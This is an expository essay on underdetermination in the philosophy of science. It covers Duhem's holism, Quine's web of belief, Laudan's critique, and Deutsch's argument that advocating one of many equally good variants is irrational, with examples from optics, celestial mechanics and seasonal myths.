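# Underdetermination: when rival theories explain the same evidence equally well, and whether it is irrational to advocate one

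## What does it mean for evidence to underdetermine a theory?

Evidence underdetermines a theory when it does not settle whether to believe that theory or an incompatible rival. The modern discussion began with the French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916), who raised the problem for physics. In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all human knowledge. Later writers have used it to argue that nobody has good reason to believe in things too small to observe, or that social interests decide which theories scientists accept.

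The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with a shopper who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. This evidence rules out many combinations, such as any with six oranges, which would have cost twelve dollars. But it leaves four possibilities: one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. Looking in the bag would show which is right. The same entry gives a scientific case that is harder to settle. If children who play violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. We would expect the same correlation in each case.

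In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), the philosopher Larry Laudan takes a theory to be any set of universal statements that purport to describe the natural world, and this report uses that deliberately minimal definition. Evidence is the observations and measurements by which people judge a theory. A prediction is a statement, derived from a theory, about what an observer will find, whether or not anyone has already looked. An auxiliary assumption is a further claim needed to derive a prediction. For example, Gillies (1995) points out in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that nobody can derive a planet's path from Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity alone. One must also assume that only gravitational forces act on the planets, that the Sun is far heavier than they are, and so on.

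Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two problems, and a scientist could solve either without solving the other. Holist underdetermination arises when a prediction fails, because the failure does not show which of the assumptions behind the prediction is false. Contrastive underdetermination arises when the same evidence supports two or more rival theories, which can happen even if no prediction has failed.

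### Failed predictions and where to put the blame

Duhem's argument for the holist problem rests on a point of logic. If a theory T by itself implied an observation O, and O turned out to be false, then T would be false too. In physics, however, the implication nearly always runs from T together with a group of auxiliary assumptions A. If O is false, it follows only that T or at least one of the assumptions in A is false, and logic does not identify which. Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* therefore compares the physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

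His main example is an experiment that many physicists regarded as decisive. On Newton's theory, light is a stream of tiny projectiles, and matter exerts forces on them at very short range. Together with some further hypotheses, this implies that the refractive index of water (a measure of how sharply light bends on entering it from air, about 1.33) equals the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air. Light should then travel about a third faster in water. On the wave theory, as *Fizeau's "aether-drag" experiment in the undergraduate laboratory* (2012) sets out, the index equals the speed in air divided by the speed in water, so light should travel about a quarter slower in water. François Arago proposed in 1838 to compare the two speeds with a rotating mirror, and Léon Foucault did so in April 1850 and found that light was slower in water.

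Arago had expected such a result to reveal the nature of light beyond doubt, but Foucault concluded only that a *system* was incompatible with the facts. *Historical synthesis supporting Duhem's demonstration of the impossibility of the 'experimentum crucis'* (2023) draws attention to this difference in caution. Duhem thought Foucault's wording was right, because the false prediction came from the projectile hypothesis joined to assumptions about how matter acts on projectiles, and the mistake could lie in those assumptions. Even reading the apparatus depended on theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault literally saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one.

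Duhem was sure that physicists could have built a theory of light as projectiles that agreed with Foucault's experiment, but he did not prove it. His better example was an experiment by Otto Wiener, meant to refute Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener derived from the hypothesis a pattern of light and dark bands, failed to find it, and declared Neumann wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré rescued the hypothesis by changing only that assumption, showing that it agrees with the experiment if brightness measures the average potential energy instead.

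Duhem still thought a physicist could be unreasonable to keep defending a theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years by altering and adding assumptions, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not compel him to, but Duhem thought Biot would have lacked "good sense" had he held out longer. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and does not come to everyone at the same time.

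The history of astronomy shows how little help good sense may give when the choice is still open. After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, the planet kept straying from the path that astronomers had calculated for it. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, lists the explanations on offer. Alexis Bouvard blamed inaccurate old observations, until new ones went astray as well. Others suggested a collision with a comet, a resisting medium or a massive moon, none of which matched the record. That left a change in the law of gravity at great distances, or an unseen planet. Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law. He calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and on the night of 23 September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune in Berlin, about one degree from the predicted place. (How much credit John Couch Adams deserves for a similar calculation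 remains in dispute.)

Mercury presented what looked like the same problem. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly shifts, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory allowed (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Observers now measure a total advance of 5599.74 arcseconds per century, and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis and the pull of the other planets account for all but about 43 of them, according to *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024). Le Verrier again proposed a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, and an amateur astronomer soon reported seeing it cross the Sun. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier conceded that the reported object was too light to produce the effect but still believed in Vulcan. Nobody ever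 confirmed a sighting of the planet.

Other repairs also failed. A ring of dust or asteroids heavy enough to move Mercury's perihelion would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that astronomers did not observe. Asaph Hall calculated that gravity would produce the missing 43 arcseconds if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2, but the same exponent gave wrong results for the other planets. In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory with general relativity, which accounts for the missing 43 arcseconds.

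Le Verrier changed an auxiliary assumption (the number of planets) on both occasions, and was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. Astronomers could not tell from the two discrepancies alone that a missing planet caused one and a fault in the law of gravity caused the other. They needed further evidence. A planet that pulls on Uranus should also be visible as a small disc through a telescope pointed at a particular patch of sky. Hall's exponent, chosen to fit Mercury's orbit, also had consequences for other planets. Duhem's argument shows that a single failed prediction does not locate the error, but it leaves open how far several tests, each relying on different assumptions, can help to locate it.

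Quine extended the argument to all of a person's beliefs. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he described these beliefs, from street names to mathematics, as one connected web that touches experience only at its edges. When experience conflicts with the web, some belief has to change, but there is wide latitude over which. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street and sees none may give up that belief, or decide that they are on another street or hallucinating. In principle they may even revise the laws of logic. Quine wrote that "any statement can be held true come what may", provided that we are willing to change enough of our other beliefs. He did not think all such adjustments sensible. People prefer to change as few beliefs as possible, starting with the least central, and they value simplicity and scope, but Quine regarded these preferences as practical and rooted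 in human psychology.

### More than one theory for the same data

Duhem had a separate objection to crucial experiments, by which he meant experiments that refute one of two theories and thereby prove the other. Even if Foucault's result had refuted the projectile hypothesis and nothing else, the wave theory would not follow unless projectiles and waves in a medium were the only possibilities. Geometers can prove a proposition by refuting its negation, since one of the two must be true, but physicists can never be sure that they have thought of every hypothesis. Duhem pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had by then found a third, in which light is a periodic electrical disturbance. This is the contrastive problem, and it would remain even if physicists always knew which hypothesis a failed prediction had refuted.

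Curve fitting shows the problem in its purest form. Suppose that three measurements yield the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The straight line

f(x) = x

passes through all three. So does the cubic

g(x) = x³ − 3x² + 3x,

since g(0) = 0, g(1) = 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 and g(2) = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. At x = 3 the two part company: the line gives 3 and the cubic gives 27 − 27 + 9 = 9.

The cubic equals x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), and the product x(x − 1)(x − 2) is zero at each of the three measured points. Any multiple of that product is also zero there, so x + kx(x − 1)(x − 2) fits the data for every number k. Its value at x = 3 is 3 + 6k, so a suitable k can produce any fourth value.

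Now suppose that someone takes the fourth measurement and finds 3. That eliminates the cubic and every other curve in the family except the line. But x + kx(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) passes through all four points for every k, and at x = 4 it gives 4 + 24k. The same method works for any number of points. We multiply together one factor for each point, so that the product is zero at all of them, and add any multiple of that product to a curve that fits the points. Infinitely many curves therefore still fit the data after each new measurement, even though it rules out infinitely many others.

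Most people would choose the straight line because it is simpler, though that may not be a reason to think it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reasonably objects that scientists rarely arrive at fundamental theories by drawing curves through points. Even when they have a row of numbers to extend, they usually know something else about them. Norton (2014), in *Invariance of Galileo's Law of Fall under a Change of the Unit of Time*, discusses a falling body that covers distances in the ratio 1 to 3 in its first two equal intervals of time. Mathematically, any number could come next. But Galileo assumed that the pattern of ratios must be the same whatever unit of time one uses. Laws on which the total distance grows as a fixed power of the time meet that condition. The body has covered 1 unit after one interval and 4 after two, so the power must be 2, the total after three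 intervals is 9, and the next number is 5. Two data points were enough given Galileo's assumption, but the assumption is a claim about nature that might have been false. The data and deductive logic alone leave endlessly many curves possible.

### Ties that later evidence could break

Claims of underdetermination can also concern either a transient tie between theories or a permanent one. A tie is transient if it holds on the current evidence but later evidence could break it, and permanent if no possible evidence could. One way a tie can be permanent is if the theories are empirically equivalent, meaning they make the same predictions about everything observable.

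Present-day cosmology may contain both transient and permanent ties. Dark energy is whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, and cosmologists do not yet know whether its properties are constant or change over time. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (2025) classes this as a transient tie, since better measurements could plausibly decide it. What dark energy consists of looks harder to settle, because theorists can easily construct many detailed models that agree with even the best measurements anyone expects to make. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) describes such models as attributing different structures to nature while making arbitrarily similar predictions.

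Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, doubts that the distinction is much use. Whenever new evidence breaks a tie, defenders of the losing theory can adjust its auxiliary assumptions until it fits again, and repeated adjustments can make a temporary tie effectively permanent. The history of Mercury's orbit suggests that this is harder than it sounds. Defenders of Newton's theory had more than fifty years and several ingenious proposals, but each repair failed somewhere else. Tulodziecki also describes Newtonian physics with Vulcan and general relativity without it as empirically equivalent until the eclipse observations of 1919. At most, they were tied on the evidence then available. They were never strictly equivalent, because general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian figure, and Vulcan was a planet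 that people could look for.

### Compatibility with the evidence is not support

A theory is logically compatible with the evidence if the two do not contradict each other. This is a very low standard. Laudan observes that "The Absolute is pure becoming" is compatible with any evidence, yet nobody would say that the evidence therefore substantially supports it. He distinguishes four relations that a theory can have to the evidence: it may be compatible with it, logically entail it, explain it, or be supported by it. A theory can have one of the weaker relations without having a stronger one. For instance, a theory built by mechanically rearranging the data entails the data but gains no support from them. Laudan complains that Quine, and many who followed him, conflated the four relations.

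Laudan's argument rests mostly on two further distinctions. One is between deductive logic and ampliative reasoning, whose conclusions go beyond what the premises guarantee, as when we infer future cases from past ones. Laudan accepts that any finite body of evidence is entailed by indefinitely many conflicting theories, as with the curves above. But this concerns deduction only, and it does not follow that the rules of ampliative reasoning also give us no grounds for choosing among those theories.

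The other distinction is between two claims about support. On the *nonuniqueness thesis*, every theory that the evidence supports has at least one rival with equal support. On the *egalitarian thesis*, every theory has as much support as any of its rivals, so a flat Earth is as credible as a round one. Laudan thinks that nonuniqueness may be true but would do little harm, since a scientist who cannot single out one theory may still have good reason to reject many others. The dramatic conclusions about science depend on the egalitarian thesis, and he finds no argument for it.

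Quine claimed that one can hold on to any theory come what may. Laudan calls this a truism if it describes what people are psychologically capable of. As a claim about what is rational, it needs a defence, which depends on how the theory is rescued. One can always make a theory compatible with awkward evidence by deleting the auxiliary assumptions that produced the failed prediction. A supporter of Newton's projectile theory of light could delete the assumptions linking refraction to speed, and Foucault's result would no longer contradict the theory. But the theory would then no longer explain refraction, and would lose much of the evidence in its favour. A better rescue would replace the deleted assumptions with new ones, so that the theory entailed what Foucault saw. Nobody has proved that suitable replacements always exist, and Quine conceded in a letter to the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum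 that his thesis was untenable on any non-trivial reading. Even if replacements did always exist, one would still have to show that believing the repaired theory was as reasonable as believing its rival.

Laudan also offers a counterexample. In the early eighteenth century, followers of Newton held that the spinning Earth must bulge at the equator, while followers of Descartes held that it was a perfect sphere or longer from pole to pole. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to measure it, using surveying methods that both sides accepted. Most of the scientists who assembled the results sympathised with the Cartesians, but they agreed with everyone else that the Earth bulged. By Laudan's account, they were roughly following the rule that when two theories make conflicting predictions, and a test presupposes neither theory, one should accept the theory whose prediction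 is correct. This rule decided between the two theories, though it did not prove Newton right or exclude theories that nobody had yet proposed. One such case is enough to refute the egalitarian thesis. Laudan allows that theories can really tie on a limited range of evidence. Ptolemy's astronomy does as well as Copernicus's if the only evidence is the direction in which each planet appears in the sky, though other kinds of evidence separate them.

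The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that Laudan takes the rules of good reasoning for granted. If all beliefs form one web, those rules are part of it, and people can revise them like any other belief. Most alternative webs look unreasonable by the present rules, but each may include different rules that make it perfectly rational. One cannot use the present rules to decide whether to keep those same rules.

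This seems right as a point about foundations, and Laudan's essay has no real answer to it. But it does not save the egalitarian thesis. That people could revise their rules does not show that any defensible set of rules supports the flat Earth as well as the round one, and no one has produced such a set. Nor does it help in an ordinary scientific dispute, where both sides already share most of their standards, as the Cartesians and Newtonians did. Anyone who claims that two theories in such a dispute have equal support has to show it for those two theories, using evidence and standards that both sides accept.

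## Why does David Deutsch say that advocating one of many equal variants is irrational?

For some theories, anyone can make up equally successful rivals in a few minutes. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, builds an argument on such theories in *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He asks why people learned so little about nature for thousands of years and then so much from the scientific revolution onward. He thinks there must be more to the answer than the common explanation that scientists began to test their theories against observation. A prophet who announces that the Sun will go out next Tuesday has a testable theory, and so does a gambler with a hunch about tonight. Deutsch uses ancient myths about the seasons, which are also testable, to work out what else was needed.

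### Two myths and a tilted planet

In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of agriculture, bargains for her release, but Persephone has to marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him every year. During each visit, Demeter is sad and orders the world to turn cold. The story is false, but it explains winter in Deutsch's sense, since it describes a state of affairs that would cause winter. It is also testable, because Demeter's sadness should make the whole Earth cold at once, but Australia is warm when Greece is cold.

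Norse mythology attributes the seasons to a war between Freyr, the god of spring, and the forces of cold and darkness. The Earth warms when he is winning and cools when he is losing. Deutsch rates this about as highly as the Greek story, because a war explains the randomness of the weather a little better and the regularity of the seasons a little worse. He then invents a variant of the Greek story that fits exactly as well as the original. In it, Persephone escapes from Hades instead of being released. Every spring, when her powers peak, she takes revenge by raiding the underworld and filling its caverns with cool air. This pushes hot air up to the surface, which causes summer, and Demeter celebrates by telling the plants to grow. Persephone's yearly journey causes summer in this version instead of winter, but someone watching the seasons from Greece would see no difference.

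Deutsch argues that if we remove every easily replaced detail from these stories, they all reduce to the same claim, that the gods did it. The magic seed could have been a magic ring, and the marriage contract could have been any other reason for doing something once a year. The author chose these details for artistic or cultural reasons, not because of anything about winter. Deutsch concludes that when many variants can account equally well for what they are meant to explain, nobody has a reason to prefer one of them, so "advocating a particular one in preference to the others is irrational".

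The same looseness makes testing almost useless. If the Greeks had learned that the southern hemisphere has summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter's sadness drives the warmth away from her and into the south. An equally small change would have accommodated weekly seasons, or no seasons at all. Someone who moves from one such story to the next after each failed prediction is dropping refuted theories, as testing requires, but learns nothing about the seasons.

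The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis leans about 23.4 degrees from the perpendicular to the plane of its orbit and keeps pointing the same way as the planet goes round the Sun. At noon in Athens, which is about 38 degrees north, the Sun is 38 − 23.4 = 14.6 degrees from directly overhead in midsummer and 38 + 23.4 = 61.4 degrees in midwinter. The heat that sunlight brings to level ground is proportional to the cosine of that angle, which is 0.97 in midsummer and 0.48 in midwinter, so the ground gets about half as much heat at noon in midwinter. Winter days are also shorter. At 38 degrees south, the figures are the same but the months are reversed.

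Deutsch calls the tilt explanation hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The Moon cannot take the Sun's place in it, because the Moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. A larger tilt would put the noon Sun at the wrong height. People can also check parts of the explanation without waiting for winter: a surface facing a fire gets hotter than one turned away from it, and a spinning ball in empty space keeps its axis pointing in one direction. By contrast, the only sign that Demeter is sad is winter itself. If travellers had found winter everywhere at once, defenders of the tilt explanation could not have saved it with a small change.

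Deutsch imagines an ancient astronomer who dislikes one consequence of the tilt theory, that the south has summer during the northern winter. The astronomer might propose instead that the seasons come when the theory predicts in the known world, and on the same dates everywhere else. This variant fits every observation the Greeks had and is just as testable as the original. But a tilted sphere cannot have the same seasons everywhere, so the astronomer has given up the tilt as the cause of winter even in Greece, and has only a rule about dates left.

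### The argument in five steps

Deutsch's sentence about advocacy compresses an argument that relies on two unstated premises, numbered 2 and 4 here:

1. A wide range of incompatible variants account equally well for some phenomenon.
2. Only how well a theory accounts for the phenomenon could be a reason to prefer it to the other variants.
3. So there is no reason to prefer any one of them.
4. It is irrational to advocate a theory in preference to others without a reason to prefer it.
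5. So it is irrational to advocate any one of the variants in preference to the others.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4. Several words in those premises are open to dispute.

The argument depends mostly on what "equally well" means. On a narrow reading, two theories account equally well for the seasons if they fit observations of the seasons to the same degree. Premise 1 is then easy to satisfy, but premise 2 is implausible, because a theory can also be better or worse depending on how it fits with other things we know. Deutsch relies on this himself when he objects that sad people do not generally cool their surroundings, which is not an observation about seasons. On a broad reading, accounting well includes fitting in with the rest of our knowledge and whatever else makes an explanation good. This makes premise 2 nearly true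 by definition, but premise 1 much harder to establish. The seed and ring variants satisfy premise 1 even on the broad reading, since nothing else anyone knows bears on which it was, but few scientific theories are so isolated from other knowledge.

The two myths Deutsch compares are not quite equal as explanations of the seasons. Real seasons are very regular, and he grants that the Greek myth explains this regularity better, so someone forced to choose between Persephone and Freyr would have a slight reason to choose Persephone. Only made-up variants of her story, such as the escape story, explain the seasons exactly as well.

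The inference doesn't depend on the phrase "wide range", because premises 2 and 4 would yield the same conclusion for two variants as for two thousand. Only four baskets fit the evidence about the shopper who spent ten dollars on apples and oranges, but it would still be arbitrary to insist on one of them. A wide range does help show what is wrong with an account. If thousands of substitutions leave the account as good as it was, its details were never connected to the phenomenon.

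The shopper example also casts doubt on Deutsch's claim that whenever people can easily vary an explanation without changing its predictions, they could just as easily vary it to make different ones. The four baskets all come to the same total, but no basket of whole apples at one dollar and oranges at two comes to $10.50, so the explanation could not be varied to fit just any receipt.

For the argument to work, a "reason" in premise 4 to prefer one theory has to be a fault in its rival that the theory itself lacks. The variants of the myth share all their faults, so there is no such reason to prefer one of them. Most philosophers would instead take a reason to prefer a theory to be a reason to think it true, or at least more probable than its rival. Deutsch denies that anyone has reasons of that kind for any theory. He follows Karl Popper (1902–1994), the philosopher who held that scientists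 guess at theories and then try to refute them. If premise 4 required a reason of that kind, it would also be irrational to advocate the theory that the Earth's axis is tilted.

The principle compares variants with one another, so it does not apply to what they share. A Greek who believed only that the gods cause winter, without choosing among the stories, would not be advocating one variant. Deutsch needs a separate objection to that position, which is that gods could account for any seasons at all. Advocating a theory, in the sense of defending it in public, also differs from believing it, and a reason to do one may not be a reason to do the other.

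### Two good explanations and a crucial test

Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, is more exact about what makes an explanation bad. It is bad, or worse than a rival, to the extent that:

- it does not seem to account for what it is meant to explain;
- it seems to clash with explanations that are good in other respects;
- people could easily adapt it to account for anything.

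Since a clash with other knowledge counts against an explanation, Deutsch must mean "equally well" in the broad sense. He also distinguishes bad explanations from false ones. A theory's truth does not change, but its quality as an explanation depends on what else people know at the time, and a good explanation may contain less truth than a bad one. So one of the easy variants could be true even if it is irrational to advocate it.

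In the 2016 paper, Deutsch also argues that many supposed rivals are only formulas, not explanations. Infinitely many formulas fit any set of data, just as infinitely many curves pass through three points, and philosophers have often concluded that scientists need a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the simplest. Deutsch thinks good explanations are scarce, and that scientists typically have one or none. He accepts Duhem's point that no experimental result contradicts a theory in isolation from other assumptions, but thinks this causes little difficulty, because few of the logically possible repairs are any good. In 2011, for example, physicists measured neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. Logically, they could have blamed relativity or any of their assumptions about the apparatus. Nobody produced a good explanation involving new laws of physics, and the cause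 turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

The distinction between a formula and an explanation is sound in clear cases. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, repeat a standard example: given the angle of the Sun, one can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height, but only the height explains the shadow. They add that philosophers have reached no consensus on what a scientific explanation is. Deutsch agrees that nobody can define one unambiguously, because people can always invent new kinds, as Darwin did. Some cases are harder. Newton's law of gravity is a formula for a force with no mechanism behind it, and so was Asaph Hall's version with the exponent 2.00000016. If Newton's law explains the orbits of the planets, Hall's would seem to have explained them too, had it been correct. Astronomers gave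 up Hall's version because it conflicted with the observed motion of the Moon, without having to decide whether it was an explanation.

Deutsch's example of a real tie involves two theories, D and E. They contradict each other, both are good explanations of everything observed so far, and the only thing wrong with either is that the other exists. He calls for a crucial test, an experiment that could make one theory problematic but not the other. Suppose that D predicts the result a₁, while E implies only that one of a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on will occur. If the experimenter gets a₂, only D becomes problematic. If the experimenter gets a₁ every time, E has made no false prediction, but only D explains the regularity. Deutsch then regards E as refuted, but only tentatively, because someone might still find a good explanation for why this experiment always gives a₁ even though E is true. Calling the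 repetition a coincidence would not help, because coincidence could account for anything.

This is more modest than the crucial experiment that Duhem attacked. Duhem objected that refuting the projectile theory of light would not prove the wave theory. Deutsch agrees, and also denies that a successful test supports the surviving theory. In his view, results that agree with a theory are simply more things for it to explain, and they help it only by creating problems for its rivals. He rejects confirmation altogether, and with it the idea that evidence should raise or lower a scientist's degree of belief in a theory.

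*The Worldview of David Deutsch*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one of his arguments for this. He says that if we expect new theories to supersede all our best theories of fundamental physics, we ought to believe the negations of our present theories. Yet our deepest knowledge of physics consists of those false theories, and their true negations explain nothing. The argument shows that scientists want more from a theory than a high probability, but probabilities could still help them choose between D and E, which both explain a great deal.

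Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that Deutsch's verdict on E is circular. Deutsch is mainly concerned with theories in which every possible result occurs, each in a different branch of the universe. If E is such a theory, it implies that a₁ will happen. Deutsch says E still fails to explain a₁ because it fails to account for a₁, but he gives no independent test of accounting for something. Bradley also argues that if we abandon confirmation, we can no longer hold that a theory that has survived severe tests deserves any degree of belief.

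The circularity matters less if E implies that only one of the results will occur, because D then plainly specifies which one and E does not. But fifty a₁s in a row seem to count against E much more heavily than two, and Deutsch deliberately sets no number at which a run becomes a regularity. Probability theory can account for this by comparing how strongly each theory predicted the run.

An experiment is therefore the obvious next step with D and E, but Deutsch thinks it would be a waste of money with the myths. He argues that if the Greeks had been looking for good explanations, they would have tried to improve on the Persephone story before paying for a voyage south. Refuting it would have left countless variants unrefuted. D and E don't have so many variants. Their details matter to the explanation, so a supporter cannot accommodate a bad result with a small change, and the result rules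 out a whole theory. In an interview for the podcast Naval, Deutsch gives the example of a chemical mixture that changes colour, changes back and then changes again. People propose two explanations of how this works, and cannot tell which is good until they do the experiment.

Taken literally, however, the five-step argument also applies to D and E, because they account equally well for everything known and none of the premises is limited to theories that are easy to vary. If premises 2 and 4 are true, it is irrational to advocate D in preference to E before the test. Deutsch does not draw this conclusion. He expects scientists who disagree about which theory is in trouble to start different research projects, and hopes that one of them will produce evidence that counts by both sides' standards. He can hold all of this consistently if "advocating" D means maintaining that it is the better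 theory, rather than proposing that people work on it. But his remarks about myths do not by themselves justify calling someone irrational for defending one of two good explanations. That charge depends on premises 2 and 4, which need their own defence.

In his own field, quantum physics, Deutsch is reluctant to accept that rival theories are equally good. In the version of quantum theory that the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, all the possible results of a measurement occur. In "collapse" theories, only one result occurs, picked at random. The usual experiments do not distinguish the two. Deutsch nevertheless thinks that collapse theories are far worse explanations, because they do not describe what happens between measurements or during a collapse, and he would rule them out without an experiment. Many physicists disagree with him. Their dispute is about premise 1, since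 both sides can accept that the theories predict the same results and still disagree about whether they explain them equally well. Deutsch admits that his three marks of a bad explanation leave room for such disagreements in good faith.

### Measuring how hard a theory is to vary

In his introduction to the Preposterous Universe podcast episode *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, the physicist Sean Carroll called Deutsch's appeal to the best explanation "a little bit fuzzy" but very similar to what scientists actually do. Several people have tried to make "hard to vary" more precise, but no measure is generally accepted.

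One difficulty is deciding which changes to allow. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, points out that enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other, so all explanations are equally easy to vary unless we restrict the permitted changes.

The discovery of Neptune shows how much the restriction matters. Le Verrier reconciled Newton's theory with the irregular orbit of Uranus by adding a planet. Newton's theory was easy to vary in 1846 if the number of planets is part of it, but it did not change at all if that number is an auxiliary assumption. It seems better to ask whether the addition was hard to vary. It was, since only a planet of roughly the right mass in roughly the right place would do. But to judge that, we need to know what astronomers knew about planets as well as what Newton's laws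 say.

*A Measure of Arbitrariness in Abductive Explanations* (2014) fixes the permitted changes in advance. It treats a name in a formal-language explanation as arbitrary if any other name from a given vocabulary could replace it and the result would still be an explanation. An explanation that refers to some unknown person u is arbitrary in this sense, but one that names Dan is not if Dan is the only visitor on record. The Persephone myth does badly by this standard because many other gods could take her place. Yet someone who believes in a single god has only one divine name in the vocabulary, so "God did it" would count as fully constrained.

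Elton proposes separating two quantities. The first, internal variability, is how much a model's workings can change while its predictions stay the same. Elton suggests measuring it by the size of the "Rashomon set", the set of models that fit the data equally well. For a neural network, a model with many adjustable numbers, this would mean counting the different settings of those numbers that give equally low error, and Elton knows of no easy way to do that.

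External variability is how much one has to change a model to fit new data. Here Elton turns to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Let s be the present model and s₁ the shortest program that reproduces the new data. The external variability of s is then

H(s₁ | s),

the length of the shortest program that yields s₁ when given s. Nobody can compute this in general, though one could approximate it by looking for the smallest change to s that reproduces the new data within some margin of error. Someone also has to choose the new data. Averaged over every possible problem, all learning methods do equally well, so Elton limits the choice to data that physical processes could generate.

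Elton counts a theory as better if it needs less change to account for the data. This is right for data that nature produces, such as southern summers, which the tilt theory explained without any change. But Deutsch wants a good theory to need a lot of change to account for data that nature does not produce. The tilt theory is good partly because its defenders would have to start from scratch if the seasons came once a week, whereas the myth would need only one new line. The same amount of change can therefore be a merit or a defect, depending on whether the data are real, and we do not know that before we look. Elton also treats both explanations and predictive formulas as functions that turn observations into predictions, so the endless curves that Deutsch dismisses would all count as variants.

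Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a more compact definition. They score an explanation E by

hv(E) = log P(x | E) − k(E),

where P(x | E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data x, and k(E) measures how complex E is. An explanation is hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, which means that no small edit to its symbols would raise the score.

Suppose that every version of the Greek myth makes a yearly winter certain. The first term is then log 1 = 0 for all of them, so their scores differ only in complexity. Deleting the seed or the marriage raises the score, and further cuts keep raising it until the story is something like "Demeter makes winter every year". Cutting "every year" would lose the prediction, and replacing Demeter with Hera barely changes the score. The long myth therefore fails the definition and the short one passes, though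 Deutsch thinks the short one is no better. If every small edit had to *lower* the score, the short myth would fail too, but so would any theory in which one can swap a word for an equally short synonym.

Simplicity is part of that definition, and some critics believe that Deutsch's criterion is nothing more than simplicity. They argue that an explanation that is hard to vary has no idle parts, and that avoiding idle parts is just Occam's razor, the old advice not to assume more than necessary. Deutsch answers that "Demeter did it" is very simple and also very easy to vary. The critics reply that those three words predict nothing, and that the full theory of Demeter is long. To match what we know, it must add that winter comes once a year, that it comes at opposite times in the two hemispheres, that the tropics have no winter, and that near the poles the midsummer Sun does not set. Each addition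 needs its own clause about what Demeter wants, whereas all four facts follow from a tilted sphere going round the Sun.

This reply is convincing up to a point, because Deutsch's example no longer counts against simplicity once we weigh it together with fit to the data. But the two standards still differ. The myth with a seed and the myth with a ring are equally simple, which is no objection to either by the standard of simplicity. For Deutsch, their being interchangeable counts against both, even if nobody has anything better. *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* (Woodward, 2024) defends a related view, that finding explanations is a goal of its own in science and that a search for simple or unifying hypotheses cannot replace it. A Greek who knew only myths and followed Occam's razor would have accepted the shortest one, while Deutsch would have told the same Greek to reject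 them all and keep looking.

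## Does every theory have a rival that fits the evidence equally well?

Deutsch's argument begins with cases like the Persephone story, which has many incompatible variants that explain the same facts equally well. Some philosophers think every scientific theory has such rivals. If they are right, the argument that it is irrational to advocate the Persephone story may also apply to the theory that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. Most people would take that as proof that the argument is mistaken.

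As Tulodziecki explains, the claim that every theory has a rival that makes the same predictions but contradicts it is sometimes called the Empirical Equivalence Thesis. The rival has to contradict the theory because a French translation of Newton's laws makes the same predictions as the original, but nobody has to choose between them. The thesis concerns only predictions, so it could be true even if some rivals were much less credible than others.

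### Moving universes and made-to-order rivals

The best-known example comes from *The Scientific Image* (1980), by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton believed that bodies move through an absolute space and that the universe as a whole is at rest in it. Suppose instead that the whole universe drifts through space at a constant velocity v. A body that would have been at position x(t) at time t is then at x(t) + vt. The drift doesn't change the distance between any two bodies, because vt cancels when we subtract one position from the other. It doesn't change their accelerations either, because v is constant. Newton's theory of gravity uses only distances, masses and accelerations, so nobody could detect the drift. Every value of v gives a different theory, and Newton knew that they all make the same predictions.

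Van Fraassen holds that science aims only at theories whose claims about observable things are true, and this tie doesn't obstruct that aim. The tie looks like a bigger problem for anyone who also hopes to learn the truth about unobservable things. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on underdetermination, replies that the value of v is an unnecessary addition. Newton's theory implies that nobody can have evidence about v, so a sensible Newtonian can drop it and keep the laws. Even a Newtonian who insists on the wrong value will be right about almost everything else.

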